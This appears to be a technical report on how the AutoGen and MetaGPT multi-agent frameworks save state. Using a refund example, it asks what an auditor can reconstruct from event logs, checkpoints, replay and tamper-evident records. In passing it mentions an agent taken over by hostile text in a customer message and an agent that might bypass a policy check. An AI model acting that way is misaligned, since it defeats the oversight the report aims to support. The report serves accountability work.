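# State management and auditability in multi-agent LLM frameworks: AutoGen, MetaGPT and LangGraph

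## What is the state of a multi-agent system, and what does an auditor need from it?

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several language-model agents on one task. It calls the models, passes messages between the agents, runs their tools (functions that query a database or send a payment, for example) and stores whatever one step must pass to the next. AutoGen, which came out of Microsoft in 2023, treats a task as a conversation between agents. Its successor is Microsoft Agent Framework. MetaGPT gives its agents roles from a software company, such as architect, developer and tester. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents the work as a graph of steps.

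The state of a multi-agent system is everything the framework must keep between steps for the run to continue: the messages so far, the variables, whose turn it is and the work still pending. Developers save it for practical reasons. LangChain lists human approval, conversational memory, debugging and recovery from failure among the features that need saved state, but not audit. An auditor who examines the run afterwards has to work from the same saved state and whatever logs and files survive. A system is auditable if the auditor can establish what it did and who or what was responsible.

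In an invented example, a customer of an online shop asks for a $400 refund. A lookup agent finds the order, a policy agent judges whether it qualifies under the shop's rules, and an approval agent sends the money. A month later, the shop's accountants dispute the payment, and someone who saw none of it has to find out what happened. Real systems do this kind of work. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) includes refunds among its examples of consequential actions that agents take through tools, and one of the six failures in its benchmark is a refund whose amount came from the order's ID number.

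### A model call keeps nothing

The models retain none of this between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface to its Claude models is stateless, so a developer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise documents each text generation request as "independent and stateless". When the policy agent takes its turn, the framework must assemble and send the agent's instructions, the customer's request and the lookup agent's findings. The model's answer depends on what the framework sent, which may not match what happened. Anthropic also allows synthetic turns in the history, which a developer writes and presents as the model's own. An auditor therefore wants the text the model received as well as the conversation the framework stored.

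OpenAI and Anthropic can also store the conversation on their servers. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, but its separate conversation objects have no such limit. Anthropic's message threads, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request, and the company deletes them within an hour of their last use. If someone disputes the refund a month later, OpenAI's default copy may be gone, and Anthropic's thread certainly will be. Even a surviving copy would contain messages and tool calls but not the framework's own state, such as the fact that the policy agent had finished and the approval agent was next.

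The framework has to hold the conversation, the position in the workflow and any memory that the agents share. LangGraph divides these between a checkpointer, which saves the state of one thread (a run, or a series of runs under one identifier), and a store, which holds facts and preferences across threads. Suppose the store contains a note that a customer deserves leniency, and the policy agent reads it before judging the customer's refund claim. An auditor who opens only the refund's thread will miss the note unless an agent copied it into the conversation.

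### Balances and transactions

A bank account has a balance and a list of transactions behind it. A balance of 600 dollars is a snapshot, a copy of the state at one moment, and does not show which transactions produced it. The list is an event log, which the bank only ever adds to and from which anyone can compute the balance. Pat Helland's essay *Immutability Changes Everything*, in ACM Queue, classifies debits and credits as observed facts and the balance as a derived one. Helland adds that accountants correct a ledger by making a new entry, never by erasing an old one.

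The wording of an entry also affects whether a program can undo the change. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, contrasts "add $10 to Martin's account" with "set Martin's account to $110". A program can undo the first by subtracting $10, but it can undo the second only if the earlier balance was stored elsewhere. Event sourcing, the design pattern Fowler describes, also requires every change to the state to go through an event, whereas an ordinary log file that a program writes alongside its state can miss changes.

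After the refund, a snapshot might show an order, a finding that it was eligible, and a $400 payment. The snapshot could look the same if the policy agent had first refused and then changed its answer, but an event log would hold both answers.

A checkpoint is a snapshot that a framework saves automatically so that a run can resume from it. LangGraph saves one at the end of every super-step, a round in which all the scheduled nodes (the steps of the graph) run, possibly in parallel, before the framework updates the state. According to LangChain, a graph of two nodes in sequence leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input and one after each node. With one node per agent, the refund would leave five. An auditor comparing two checkpoints could see that eligibility went from blank to yes, but a refusal and a second attempt inside a single node would leave no checkpoint of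 their own.

Where the data is stored also matters, because memory held in a process is lost when the program stops, while durable storage, such as a file or a database, survives a restart. LangChain supplies an in-memory checkpointer "for experimentation" and others for production that write to databases such as Postgres. If the shop never switched from the in-memory checkpointer to a production one, its accountants will probably find nothing a month later. Even if it did switch, someone with the right password may still be able to change the records in the database.

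### Three things that go by the name of replay

Reconstruction computes a past state from stored data without calling any model. Recorded replay runs the code again using the stored outputs of models and tools. Re-execution runs the steps again with new model and tool calls, which may give different results.

Writers on agents use "replay" for more than one of these. LangChain's replay is re-execution, because it reruns every node after the chosen checkpoint, including model calls. Chawla and Koul's "full replay" is recorded replay, in which every model call, tool call and routing decision returns its recorded output. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which returns a stored answer whenever a new request has the same hash (a short fingerprint of the data) as a recorded one. Some schemes combine these approaches. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) contrasts a live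 rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, with a controlled replay, in which tool responses are frozen. It warns that a fixed list of responses fails once the agent asks something new.

If the accountants run the three agents on the refund request again and get a refusal, they learn what the system does today, with today's order data. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls such a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction". It may also issue another 400-dollar refund. Fowler warned two decades ago that outside systems cannot distinguish a replay from real processing, so the link to a payment service needs a way to switch itself off during a replay.

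### What the auditor asks

Whoever investigates the refund has four questions:

1. Is the history complete and permanent?
2. Can the run be reproduced?
3. Who decided, and on what grounds?
4. Can an outsider check the record?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a defensible answer would need. They reserve "accountability" for the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work itself. An audit in their scheme ends in a verdict with five slots,

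V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Each slot depends on a different property of the system. In the same order, these are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

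Whether the history is complete depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage. If a log shows that the approval agent called the payment service but omits the amount, Nian and colleagues would count the action as covered but not recoverable. Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases around the action (retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents). In their example, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt and a human has approved the second. If only the final email is recorded, nobody can tell whether the agent behaved properly or bypassed the check. They acknowledge that their measure of coverage does not by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. Permanence belongs under evidence integrity, where the lowest level of protection is a log whose entries nobody can delete or reorder.

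Nian and colleagues do not treat reproducing a run as a separate dimension. They want enough recorded detail to reconstruct each action, which a system could provide without being able to run its code against stored outputs. Reproducibility still deserves separate treatment, because a dispute often depends on whether the same inputs would have led to the same payment.

"Who decided" is responsibility attribution. The approval agent sent the money, but it relied on the policy agent's finding, which relied on the lookup agent's, so a record that names only the approval agent leaves out part of the decision. "On what grounds" is partly policy checkability, meaning that the record contains enough to decide mechanically whether the system followed a rule. Suppose the shop requires a human to approve any refund above 250 dollars. If no relevant entry has a field for the approver, compliance is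 undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove, with an argument they admit is not deep, that when every relevant step lacks a field the policy needs, logging other events does not help. Someone therefore has to choose the fields before a dispute arises.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A record of one does not establish the other. For example, a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it. If the policy agent read the note about leniency and then approved the refund, the record might prove that the note reached the agent but leave open whether the note had any weight under the shop's rules.

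An outsider's ability to check the record depends on evidence integrity, which Nian and colleagues grade from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. Level 1 is an append-only log. At level 2, each entry carries a hash that links it to its neighbours, so a change to one invalidates the links after it. At level 3, digital signatures let a third party verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. The other four dimensions depend on this one, because even a complete and well-attributed history is weak evidence if the system's operator could have rewritten it.

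The framework is useful as a checklist but less settled as a standard. Whether a system counts as auditable depends on thresholds chosen for each deployment, and Nian and colleagues offer no empirical guidance on where to set them. They argue only informally that five dimensions suffice. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as the 250-dollar limit, and not whether the policy agent interpreted a vague returns policy sensibly.

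### The charge against the frameworks

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, February 2026) argues that AutoGen, MetaGPT and LangGraph typically store mutable state as snapshots instead of a log of changes. According to the paper, they also have no native mechanism for deterministic replay of the complete trail of decisions, and no contract that formally bounds the "blast radius" of a compromised agent, meaning everything the agent could affect if, for example, hostile text in a customer's message took control of it.

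The paper backs this with a comparison that also takes in CrewAI, another framework. AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI receive identical marks.

| Capability | AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI | MetaGPT | ESAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable event log | no | no | yes |
| Deterministic replay | no | no | yes |
| Boundary contracts (rules on what an agent may do in each type of task) | no | partial | yes |
| Constrained JSON output (answers in a fixed machine-readable format) | no | yes | yes |
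| Several agents at once | yes | yes | yes |
| Hash-verified projection (a fingerprint check on the state computed from the log) | no | no | yes |
| Specialised roles | yes | yes | yes |
| Finished tasks cannot be reopened | no | no | yes |
| Containment of the blast radius | no | partial | yes |

The last column describes the author's own proposal, ESAA (Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents), a rival design built around an event log. Some of the rows, such as the rule about finished tasks, are features of that design more than requirements any auditor would start from. The comparison cites little evidence about the competitors: one 2023 source each for AutoGen and MetaGPT, one 2024 source for LangGraph, and none for CrewAI. The criticisms may still be right, but they need to be checked against the frameworks' own code and documentation.

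Some of the wording needs clarifying before anyone can test it. "Mutable snapshots" combines two claims, that a framework saves states instead of a list of changes and that it overwrites those states. A framework that overwrites a single saved state is like a bank that keeps only today's balance. One that adds a new snapshot each time also has no list of transactions, but it preserves its earlier states. In ESAA, "deterministic replay" means reconstruction, in which the log is processed from its first event to rebuild the state and hashes are then compared. This differs from recorded replay, and a framework could support either one without the other. The word "native" also matters, because Chawla and Koul's separate tool can instrument a set of LangGraph nodes with one added call.

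The blast radius matters more for prevention than for evidence, but it affects the audit because an auditor needs to know who decided. If the payment tool isn't restricted to the approval agent, the record has to show which of the three agents used it.

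## How does AutoGen store a conversation between agents?

AutoGen keeps a conversation as lists of messages in the program's memory. The component that runs the discussion has one list, and each agent has its own. The conversation is saved to disk only when the developer's code calls `save_state()` and writes the result to a file or a database. The saved state includes the messages the agents wrote to each other but not their instructions, models or tools, which the developer sets in code.

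### From chat histories to message passing

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) proposed building applications from "conversable" agents, which exchange messages and build an internal context from them. An agent's replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or a mix of these. Two agents need no controller, because each automatically answers the other until a termination condition ends the exchange. In larger groups, a manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects its response and broadcasts it to the other agents.

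The developer defines an agent's role mostly in text, by giving the agent a name, a description that helps a model decide when the agent should speak, and a system message with the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. The shop's policy agent uses a general-purpose model, and the instructions in its system message to apply the refund rules make it a policy agent. The approval agent also needs a payment tool, which the developer attaches in code.

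In their ethics statement, Wu and colleagues wrote that users should be able to trace how the agents reached a decision. But in version 0.2 each agent held its chat history in memory, and according to Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* there was no built-in way to save it. Developers had to copy the `chat_messages` attribute out of each agent and pass it back in later. To resume a group chat, they also had to save and reload its messages by hand.

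Microsoft released version 0.4 in January 2025, and its *AutoGen reimagined* (2025) presented the release as a complete redesign. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, users had struggled with limited debugging and intervention and had asked for stronger observability. The new version introduced `save_state()` and `load_state()`. It also made messaging asynchronous, so an agent can send a message without waiting for the answer, and each message triggers the code that handles it when it arrives. Microsoft calls this architecture event-driven, but the events are the messages themselves, and AutoGen does not have to keep a log of them.

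### A group chat, step by step

Suppose the shop builds its refund system with AgentChat, the higher-level of version 0.4's two programming layers, as a team of three agents that speak in a fixed order. A run would go like this:

1. The customer's request enters the manager's message thread, and the manager relays it to all three agents. Each agent sits in a container that holds incoming messages in a buffer until the agent's turn.
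2. The manager selects the lookup agent. The container hands over the buffered messages, and the agent adds them to its model context, its own list of messages for the model.
3. The agent puts its system message in front of that list and calls the model. If the model requests a search of the order database, the agent runs the search at once and adds both the request and the result to its model context.
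4. The agent returns a response. The manager adds the response and the tool call to its thread, while the other two containers receive only the response.
5. The manager checks the termination condition. If the conversation should continue, it selects the policy agent, and the process repeats from step 2.

The lists therefore differ. The policy agent never receives the lookup agent's tool call. It receives the lookup agent's response, which by default contains the tool's output but not the tool's name or arguments, as Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent* shows. If the lookup agent searched for the wrong order number, the policy agent might receive a plausible order and evaluate that one. An auditor could find the wrong number in the lookup agent's model context or in the manager's thread.

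An agent's model context may also store material that its model never received. The default context passes on every message, but a developer can choose a buffered version that sends only the most recent ones, such as the last ten in an example from Microsoft's migration guide. The agent also removes images when its model cannot process them.

Memory is easier to audit. An agent with a memory store attached queries it before calling the model and adds the results to the model context. If the policy agent retrieved the note about leniency this way, the note would appear among its saved messages, but the rest of the store would not.

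### Choosing the next speaker

The simplest arrangement is a fixed speaking order. The manager stores the next agent's position in the list, and Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._round_robin_group_chat* shows that the manager adds one to this position after each selection and returns to zero after the last agent. Anyone with the list can therefore work out which agent should have spoken at each turn.

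In a selector team, a model chooses the next speaker. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* explains that the manager sends the model the candidates' names and descriptions along with the conversation so far, and the model picks one name. By default, no agent speaks twice in a row unless it is the only one available. Developers can use Python functions to override the model's choice or narrow the candidates. In the refund example, the model could pick the approval agent right after the lookup agent, and the request would not be checked against the shop's policy.

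The model may also fail to name a valid speaker within the permitted number of attempts (three by default). The manager then falls back on the previous speaker, even if the developer has forbidden repeated turns, as extrasmall0 pointed out in *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*. The code logs a warning when this happens. The manager's saved state has a field for the previous speaker's name but none for the selector's prompt, its answer or the failed attempts.

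A commit by EeS (2025) added an event, off by default, that reports each selection and contains only the chosen agent's name. The event goes to the output stream, which an application can display, and the commit adds no code to store it in the manager's thread.

Agents in a Swarm team can pass work to each other. An agent's model calls a special tool to hand over the work, and the agent then returns a message that names the next agent. If the model requests several handoffs at once, only the first takes effect. Because the handoff is a message, the thread shows which agent passed on the refund and which agent received it.

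AutoGen also includes Magentic-One, a team led by an orchestrator that plans and delegates the work. According to Microsoft's *Magentic-One*, the orchestrator keeps a task ledger and a progress ledger, and revises the task ledger when work stalls. By default, the team allows three stalls before it makes a new plan. Its saved state has fields for the task, the facts, the plan, and the number of rounds and stalls. The facts and the plan are each a single piece of text, with no field for earlier versions, and the progress ledger has no field of its own. The `facts` field may also include guesses, since Microsoft's *autogen magentic one* describes the task ledger as a collection of facts and educated guesses.

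### What `save_state()` returns

The method collects each agent's state in turn, then the manager's, and returns everything as a Python dictionary, which is a set of named values. It would return roughly the following for the shop's fixed-order team after the $400 refund. The example replaces the messages with short descriptions and omits the repeated type and version fields.

```
{
  "type": "TeamState",
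  "version": "1.0.0",
  "agent_states": {
    "lookup_agent": {
      "agent_state": {"llm_context": {"messages": [
        "refund request",
        "call to order search",
        "order record"]}},
      "message_buffer": ["policy finding", "payment confirmation"]
    },
    "policy_agent": {
      "agent_state": {"llm_context": {"messages": [
        "refund request",
        "order record",
        "policy finding"]}},
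      "message_buffer": ["payment confirmation"]
    },
    "approval_agent": {
      "agent_state": {"llm_context": {"messages": [
        "refund request",
        "order record",
        "policy finding",
        "call to payment tool, amount 400",
        "payment confirmation"]}},
      "message_buffer": []
    },
    "RoundRobinGroupChatManager": {
      "message_thread": [
        "refund request",
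        "call to order search",
        "search result",
        "lookup agent's response",
        "policy finding",
        "call to payment tool, amount 400",
        "payment result",
        "approval agent's response"],
      "current_turn": 0,
      "next_speaker_index": 0
    }
  }
}
```

Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.state* lists the fields:

- `agent_states` contains one entry for each agent, under the agent's name, and one for the manager.
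- `llm_context` is the agent's model context.
- `message_buffer` contains messages that have arrived since the agent's last turn. Its model has not received them, so the lookup agent's model knows nothing of the payment.
- `message_thread` is the manager's list, and the nearest thing in the dictionary to a history of the whole run.
- `current_turn` is a counter that does not survive the end of a run. In the example that Microsoft's *Managing State* prints, it stands at 0 after the agent has answered.
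- `next_speaker_index` points to the next agent in a fixed order. It is 0 here because the order has come round to the lookup agent again. A selector team saves `previous_speaker` instead, and a Swarm team `current_speaker`.

With this dictionary, the shop's accountants could read the customer's request, the order record, the policy agent's finding, and the amount that the approval agent sent to the payment tool. If the policy agent had refused on one turn and approved on a later one, the thread would contain both answers. Dos Santos Filho, who criticizes AutoGen for storing snapshots, is right about the format but overlooks the message history that each snapshot contains. His source for AutoGen also predates `save_state()`.

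Human approval is harder to establish. AutoGen can include a person in the team as an agent, and that person's answer would then appear in the thread. Without that answer, the accountants cannot tell whether nobody approved the refund or a manager approved it by email.

The dictionary has no identifier for the run either. Until release 0.4.9 it included a team ID, which AutoGen generated for each team object. Microsoft removed the ID so that developers could move a saved state between teams and runtimes, so the shop would now have to put the order number in the file name or in a database column. The version number doesn't help to date a file, because it is 1.0.0 in both the current format and Microsoft's older printed example, which has the team ID and a field named `llm_messages` instead of `llm_context`.

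### The developer has to ask for it

AutoGen does not write this dictionary to storage automatically. In Microsoft's tutorial on managing state, the developer calls `save_state()` and then uses separate lines of code to write the result to a file. If the shop's program stops before the file is written, the thread and the model contexts are lost. A completed run returns a result object with the messages from that task, but this object also exists only in memory until someone stores it. In Microsoft's *Get current message thread from a group chat team* (2025), an AutoGen maintainer proposed a public method for getting the thread alone.

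`save_state()` may still not capture everything. AutoGen's standard agent type, the assistant agent, saves its model context. A custom agent, written from scratch, saves an empty state unless the developer writes a method for saving it. Suppose the shop wrote its own policy agent without this method, and the agent kept a count of each customer's earlier refunds and refused the fourth. The dictionary would have an entry for the policy agent, but the count would be missing and AutoGen would raise no error. The agent's messages would still be in the manager's thread, so the accountants could read a refusal but not the refund count it was based on.

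### Instructions, models and tools stay in the code

Even an assistant agent saves only its messages. The dictionary omits the system message, the tools, and the model's name and settings. The accountants could read that the policy agent found the refund eligible, but not the rules its system message contained at the time. AutoGen does record how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model read for a given message. An auditor might notice from this number that the model read more text than the saved messages contain, but could not recover what is missing.

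This separation also affects loading. Suppose that after the refund, the shop changes the policy agent's system message to raise the limit for human approval from 250 to 500 dollars, and moves the agent to a cheaper model. The old state still loads without an error. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat*, `load_state()` checks that the dictionary has a valid format and contains an entry for each current agent and for the manager. The assistant agent then loads its old messages without comparing prompts, tools or models. The team's code also doesn't check for entries that match no current agent, so the shop could remove the policy agent and still load the same file.

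This lets a developer correct a faulty prompt and continue the same conversation, but it makes auditing harder. Messages written under the old and new prompts then appear in a single thread under the same agent's name, with nothing to mark where the prompt changed.

AutoGen can save the missing parts separately. The method `dump_component()` writes out the configuration of an agent or a team, which Microsoft's *Component config* compares to a reusable blueprint. The same page is stricter about state, which must give back "the exact same object" when loaded. An assistant agent's saved state doesn't meet that standard by itself, because the developer also has to supply a matching agent.

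| Missing from the saved state | Does `dump_component()` keep it? |
|---|---|
| System message | yes |
| Model name and settings | yes, except secrets such as access keys |
| Function tools | yes, since version 0.4.4 |
| Permitted handoffs | yes |
| Termination condition | yes |
| Type of model context, including any limit | yes |
| Custom function for choosing speakers | no |

The last row comes from Microsoft's *Serializing Components*, which says that AutoGen ignores such functions when it writes or reads a configuration. The page also says that AutoGen cannot yet write out tools, but this is out of date because Microsoft's *Releases* lists function tools among the additions in version 0.4.4.

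A shop that saved both the state and the configuration after every refund would have a much better record. It would still need its own way to link the two, because the saved state has no field identifying its configuration. An auditor should read the configuration as text rather than load it, because Microsoft warns that loading can execute code and recommends loading only files from trusted sources.

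### Saving in the middle of a run

AutoGen used to require a team to stop before its state could be saved. Microsoft removed this requirement on the grounds that `save_state()` only reads data. It acknowledged that state saved during a run may be inconsistent, and the documentation still recommends waiting until the team has stopped.

The inconsistency can arise because the method copies the entries one at a time, with the manager's last. If the approval agent sends the money after its entry is copied but before the manager's is, the manager's thread will include a payment that is missing from the approval agent's messages. Someone who opened the file a month later could easily mistake this for tampering.

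Human approval makes the problem more likely, because a team that waits for a person inside a run still counts as running. In *Agentchat_fastapi sample not saving history / state in json*, Akashprasad123 reported that one of Microsoft's sample applications was not storing its conversations. The reply was that state cannot be saved while a team is running, and that the application would have to involve the human some other way. The first claim is too strong, since the current code does allow saving during a run, but the advice agrees with Microsoft's own. If a refund waits overnight for a manager's approval, it is safer to end the run, save the state, and start a new run when the answer arrives.

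### AutoGen in maintenance

These gaps will probably remain in AutoGen. In 2025, Microsoft announced in *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would merge with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework, to form Microsoft Agent Framework. AutoGen still receives critical bug fixes and security patches, but its maintainers do not plan to add significant features. Microsoft described this to VentureBeat as "maintenance mode" and said that it planned no breaking changes, so existing systems can keep using the present format.

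AutoGen's successor reached release-candidate status on 19 February 2026, when Microsoft (2026) urged developers to move their projects over, and version 1.0 followed in April. The new framework keeps some of AutoGen's design. In July, Microsoft (2026) described its Magentic pattern, in which a manager agent writes a plan, assigns the work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when progress stalls. The framework represents the work as a graph, as LangGraph does, and can save checkpoints of a workflow as it runs.

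## How does MetaGPT store shared memory and the work of its roles?

MetaGPT keeps a run's messages in the program's memory, in a shared history and in a separate list for each role. When the run ends or fails, the framework writes all of this to one file, `team.json`, a step that AutoGen leaves to the developer. The documents and code that the roles produce go into a project folder.

### A software company in miniature

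Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, built the framework around standard operating procedures, the written routines that tell each employee what to do and what to hand over. They argued that free conversation distorts information as it passes between agents, as in the telephone game. Their software company has five roles, which work in a fixed order:

| Role | Works from | Hands over |
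|---|---|---|
| Product manager | the user's request | a requirements document |
| Architect | the requirements document | a design with file lists, data structures and interfaces |
| Project manager | the design | a list of tasks |
| Engineer | the tasks and the design | code |
| Tester (QA engineer) | the code | test cases |

Each role has a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and must produce its output in a set format. The engineer runs its code against tests and may retry up to three times.

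Fixed formats can help an auditor. If the shop's policy agent had to record the rule it applied, the amount and the name of the human approver in separate fields, the accountants could check the 250-dollar limit by reading a field. However, a language model would fill in these fields, so a name in the approver field would not prove that the person had approved anything.

### How a message reaches the next role

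The roles share a message pool, which the code calls the environment. Documentation from DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, and source code quoted in a Chinese tutorial, *MetaGPT day06 Environment组件源码 多智能体辩论*, show how a message travels:

1. A role finishes its work and publishes the result to the environment. If it carried out several actions in a fixed order, it publishes only the last result.
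2. The environment puts the message in the private buffer of each role it is addressed to. By default, that means every role.
3. Each role checks its buffer for messages that matter to it. As DeepWisdom's *agent communication* explains, a role subscribes to messages by the kind of action that caused them. The architect, for example, watches for the action that writes requirements.
4. The role adds the messages it observes to its own memory, which DeepWisdom's *Use Memories* describes as a list of messages. If it finds nothing relevant, it waits.
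5. The role acts, stores its result in its own memory, and publishes.

The team repeats this in rounds, three by default, and stops early if every role is idle or the cost of the model calls reaches the budget.

Subscriptions limit the information each role has. In a test that DeepWisdom documents, role B subscribes to role A's action and doesn't react to the user's request, which is also missing from the sample of role B's memory. A policy agent that subscribed only to order lookups would decide on a refund without reading the customer's message. In AutoGen's group chat, every agent would receive that message.

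### Fields for origin and destination

Three fields record where a message came from and where it went. The table shows their default values, as alexanderwu defined them in *schema.py* (2023).

| Field | What it holds | If left blank |
|---|---|---|
| `cause_by` | the kind of action that produced the message | `UserRequirement` |
| `sent_from` | the role that sent it | an empty string |
| `send_to` | the recipients | everyone |

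The first default could mislead an auditor. If the shop's code published a payment message without setting `cause_by`, the saved file would attribute the message to a user's request. Even when a developer sets all three fields correctly, the fields identify only an action and a role, which doesn't establish who was responsible.

A message also has a random identifier, its text and, if the role used a set format, the structured values. It has no timestamp. The program's log includes times but is separate from the saved state, so an auditor with only `team.json` has to rely on the order of the messages.

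These details come from a February 2025 copy of the source code. A later change to MetaGPT's documentation lists the same three fields and adds `metadata`, a general-purpose dictionary where a developer could store a timestamp.

### From several files to one

MetaGPT introduced saving in version 0.6 in January 2024, and version 0.7 followed five weeks later. The version 0.6 edition of DeepWisdom's *Serialization & Breakpoint Recovery* describes a folder of separate files, while the later edition describes a single file.

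| Content | Version 0.6 | From version 0.7, in `team.json` |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and budget | `team_info.json` | `idea` and `investment` |
| List of roles | `roles.json` | `env.roles` |
| Shared history | `history.json` | `env.history` |
| A role's messages | `memory.json`, one per role | `rc.memory` in the role's entry |
| A role's goal, actions and position | `role_info.json`, one per role | the rest of the role's entry |

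DeepWisdom made the change so that new features would change the storage format less. An auditor would find much the same information in either version. In the samples of the shared history, role A's result appears as a sentence in the older version and as a structured value in the newer one. The sentence is still stored in the memory of any role that observed the message.

According to DeepWisdom, MetaGPT saves when an exception occurs or the run ends normally. DeepWisdom adds that memory should be saved continuously to ensure its integrity, but MetaGPT doesn't do this. The interruptions MetaGPT handles this way are model calls that still fail after several retries, output that the program cannot parse, and a user pressing Ctrl-C. In a power cut, the program could not save, and the messages since the start of the run would be lost. By default, every run writes to the same path, so a new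 run replaces the previous run's file.

`team.json` is therefore a checkpoint, but there is only one per run, where LangGraph saves one after every super-step.

### Resuming an interrupted run

To resume, the user restarts MetaGPT with the path of the saved folder. The program then has to find the message the interrupted role was working on and the action it had reached.

The message poses a problem because the role stored it in memory before starting work. If MetaGPT loaded that memory unchanged, the role would treat the message as old and do nothing. MetaGPT therefore deletes the message from the role's memory after the failure, so that the role can observe it again. A separate field, `latest_observed_msg`, holds a copy. (DeepWisdom's sample file doesn't quite match this description, because the message is still in the memory list as well.)

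Each role numbers its actions from zero, and its `state` field holds the number of the current action, or -1 when the role has finished.

DeepWisdom demonstrates recovery with a test in which role A has one action and role B has two, the second of which always fails. After the restart, role A's action and role B's first action do not run again. Role B resumes at its second action, which fails again.

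When it restarts, MetaGPT publishes the user's request again under a new identifier, so the request appears twice in the shared history. In the shop's file, the customer would appear to have asked for the refund twice. The test also starts again with all three rounds available. The saved spending total may be lost too. FoundationAgents' *Pull requests*, a list of proposed changes to MetaGPT's code, includes a March 2026 fix for a fault that discards the saved cost manager on loading.

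Messages that a role has received but not yet read may also be missing from a saved team. The code in *team.py* saves the team through a general method that converts its objects to plain data (alexanderwu, 2023). Each role's buffer holds these messages in a private attribute, which the method skips, and DeepWisdom's sample file has no entry for them. The sender's memory would still contain the message, but the recipient might never act on it.

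Recovery can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the payment service accepts the $400 refund, but the connection drops before the approval agent's action returns. MetaGPT records the action as unfinished and runs it again on restart. The customer then gets a second $400 unless the payment service rejects duplicates.

### The refund in `team.json`

The shop could build its three agents as MetaGPT roles. In this version, the policy agent has two actions, selecting the rules that apply and then judging the refund. After a successful run, `team.json` would look roughly like the example below, which replaces most messages with short descriptions and omits many fields.

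```
{
  "idea": "refund request",
  "investment": 10.0,
  "env": {
    "roles": {
      "Lookup": {
        "actions": ["FindOrder"],
        "rc": {
          "watch": ["UserRequirement"],
          "state": -1,
          "memory": ["refund request", "order record"]
        }
      },
      "Policy": {
        "actions": ["SelectRules", "JudgeRefund"],
        "rc": {
          "watch": ["FindOrder"],
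          "state": -1,
          "memory": ["order record", "selected rules", "policy finding"]
        }
      },
      "Approval": {
        "actions": ["SendRefund"],
        "rc": {
          "watch": ["JudgeRefund"],
          "state": -1,
          "memory": [
            {
              "content": "The order qualifies for a refund.",
              "instruct_content": {"eligible": "yes", "amount": 400},
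              "cause_by": "JudgeRefund",
              "sent_from": "Policy",
              "send_to": ["<all>"]
            },
            "payment confirmation"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    "history": "refund request, order record, policy finding, payment confirmation"
  }
}
```

The accountants could follow the refund from the request to the payment. They would find the selected rules only in the policy agent's memory, because that agent published only its final result. If the agent had refused the refund in one round and approved it in a later one, its memory would contain both findings.

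Unlike AutoGen's saved state, the file also keeps each action's `prefix`, the standing instruction that gives the role's name, goal and constraints. If the shop wrote the 250-dollar limit into the policy agent's constraints, the accountants could read the limit as it stood when MetaGPT saved the file. The file would not include any instructions in the action's own code, because it identifies that code only by its class name. When MetaGPT loads the file, it looks up that name and uses whatever code the class now contains.

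MetaGPT records the payment in less detail than AutoGen, which stores a tool call and its arguments as a message. If the code of `SendRefund` contacts the payment service directly, `team.json` contains only what the action returns. If that were just "payment sent", the accountants would see the amount that the policy agent approved, but not the amount that the shop paid.

Several intermediate states would leave no copy in the file:

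- **The team between two roles.** MetaGPT saves no snapshot after the lookup agent finishes and before the policy agent starts. The accountants could work out which messages existed at that point, but not whether anyone changed a role's settings during the run.
- **Attempts inside one action.** If the code of `JudgeRefund` asked the model twice and kept the second answer, the first would never become a message.
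- **Earlier results of a planned task.** MetaGPT has a class for plans, which lists tasks with their code and results. When a program resets a task, the class blanks both.

### The project folder

For a software project, MetaGPT also saves the roles' work in a repository, separate from `team.json`. According to MetaGPT's package page, the command `metagpt "Create a 2048 game"` creates this repository in the `workspace` folder. It holds the requirements, designs and code that the roles produced, while `team.json` is in `workspace/storage/team`. An auditor could read the architect's design in the repository, then look in `team.json` for the messages that led to it.

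The code treats the project folder as a repository in git, the standard tool for keeping earlier versions of files. In alexanderwu's code, the team archives the project once, after its last round, unless a developer has switched this off. A completed run therefore probably adds one entry to the version history, containing the files as they stood at the end. If the engineer wrote three versions of a file, the first two would be missing from the history unless something else had committed them.

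An exception ends the run before the archiving step, and the code treats exhausting the team's budget as an exception. A failed run may leave a `team.json` and some unarchived files, which the next run could change without a trace in git.

This folder would be of little use to the shop because its roles exchange messages about an order and don't write design documents. Unless their actions save files, `team.json` is the main record of the refund.

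### Maintenance in 2026

Development of the open-source project has nearly stopped. Beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), from a site that tracks open-source software, dated the last code change to 21 January 2026. In May it classed the project as "dying", with an activity score of 0.3 out of 10. Beam says it applies this label aggressively, and MetaGPT still had about 68,000 stars on GitHub, but DEV.co's *MetaGPT* also puts the last update in January 2026 and lists an April 2024 version as the latest GitHub release. The package page offers a slightly newer version, 0.8.2.

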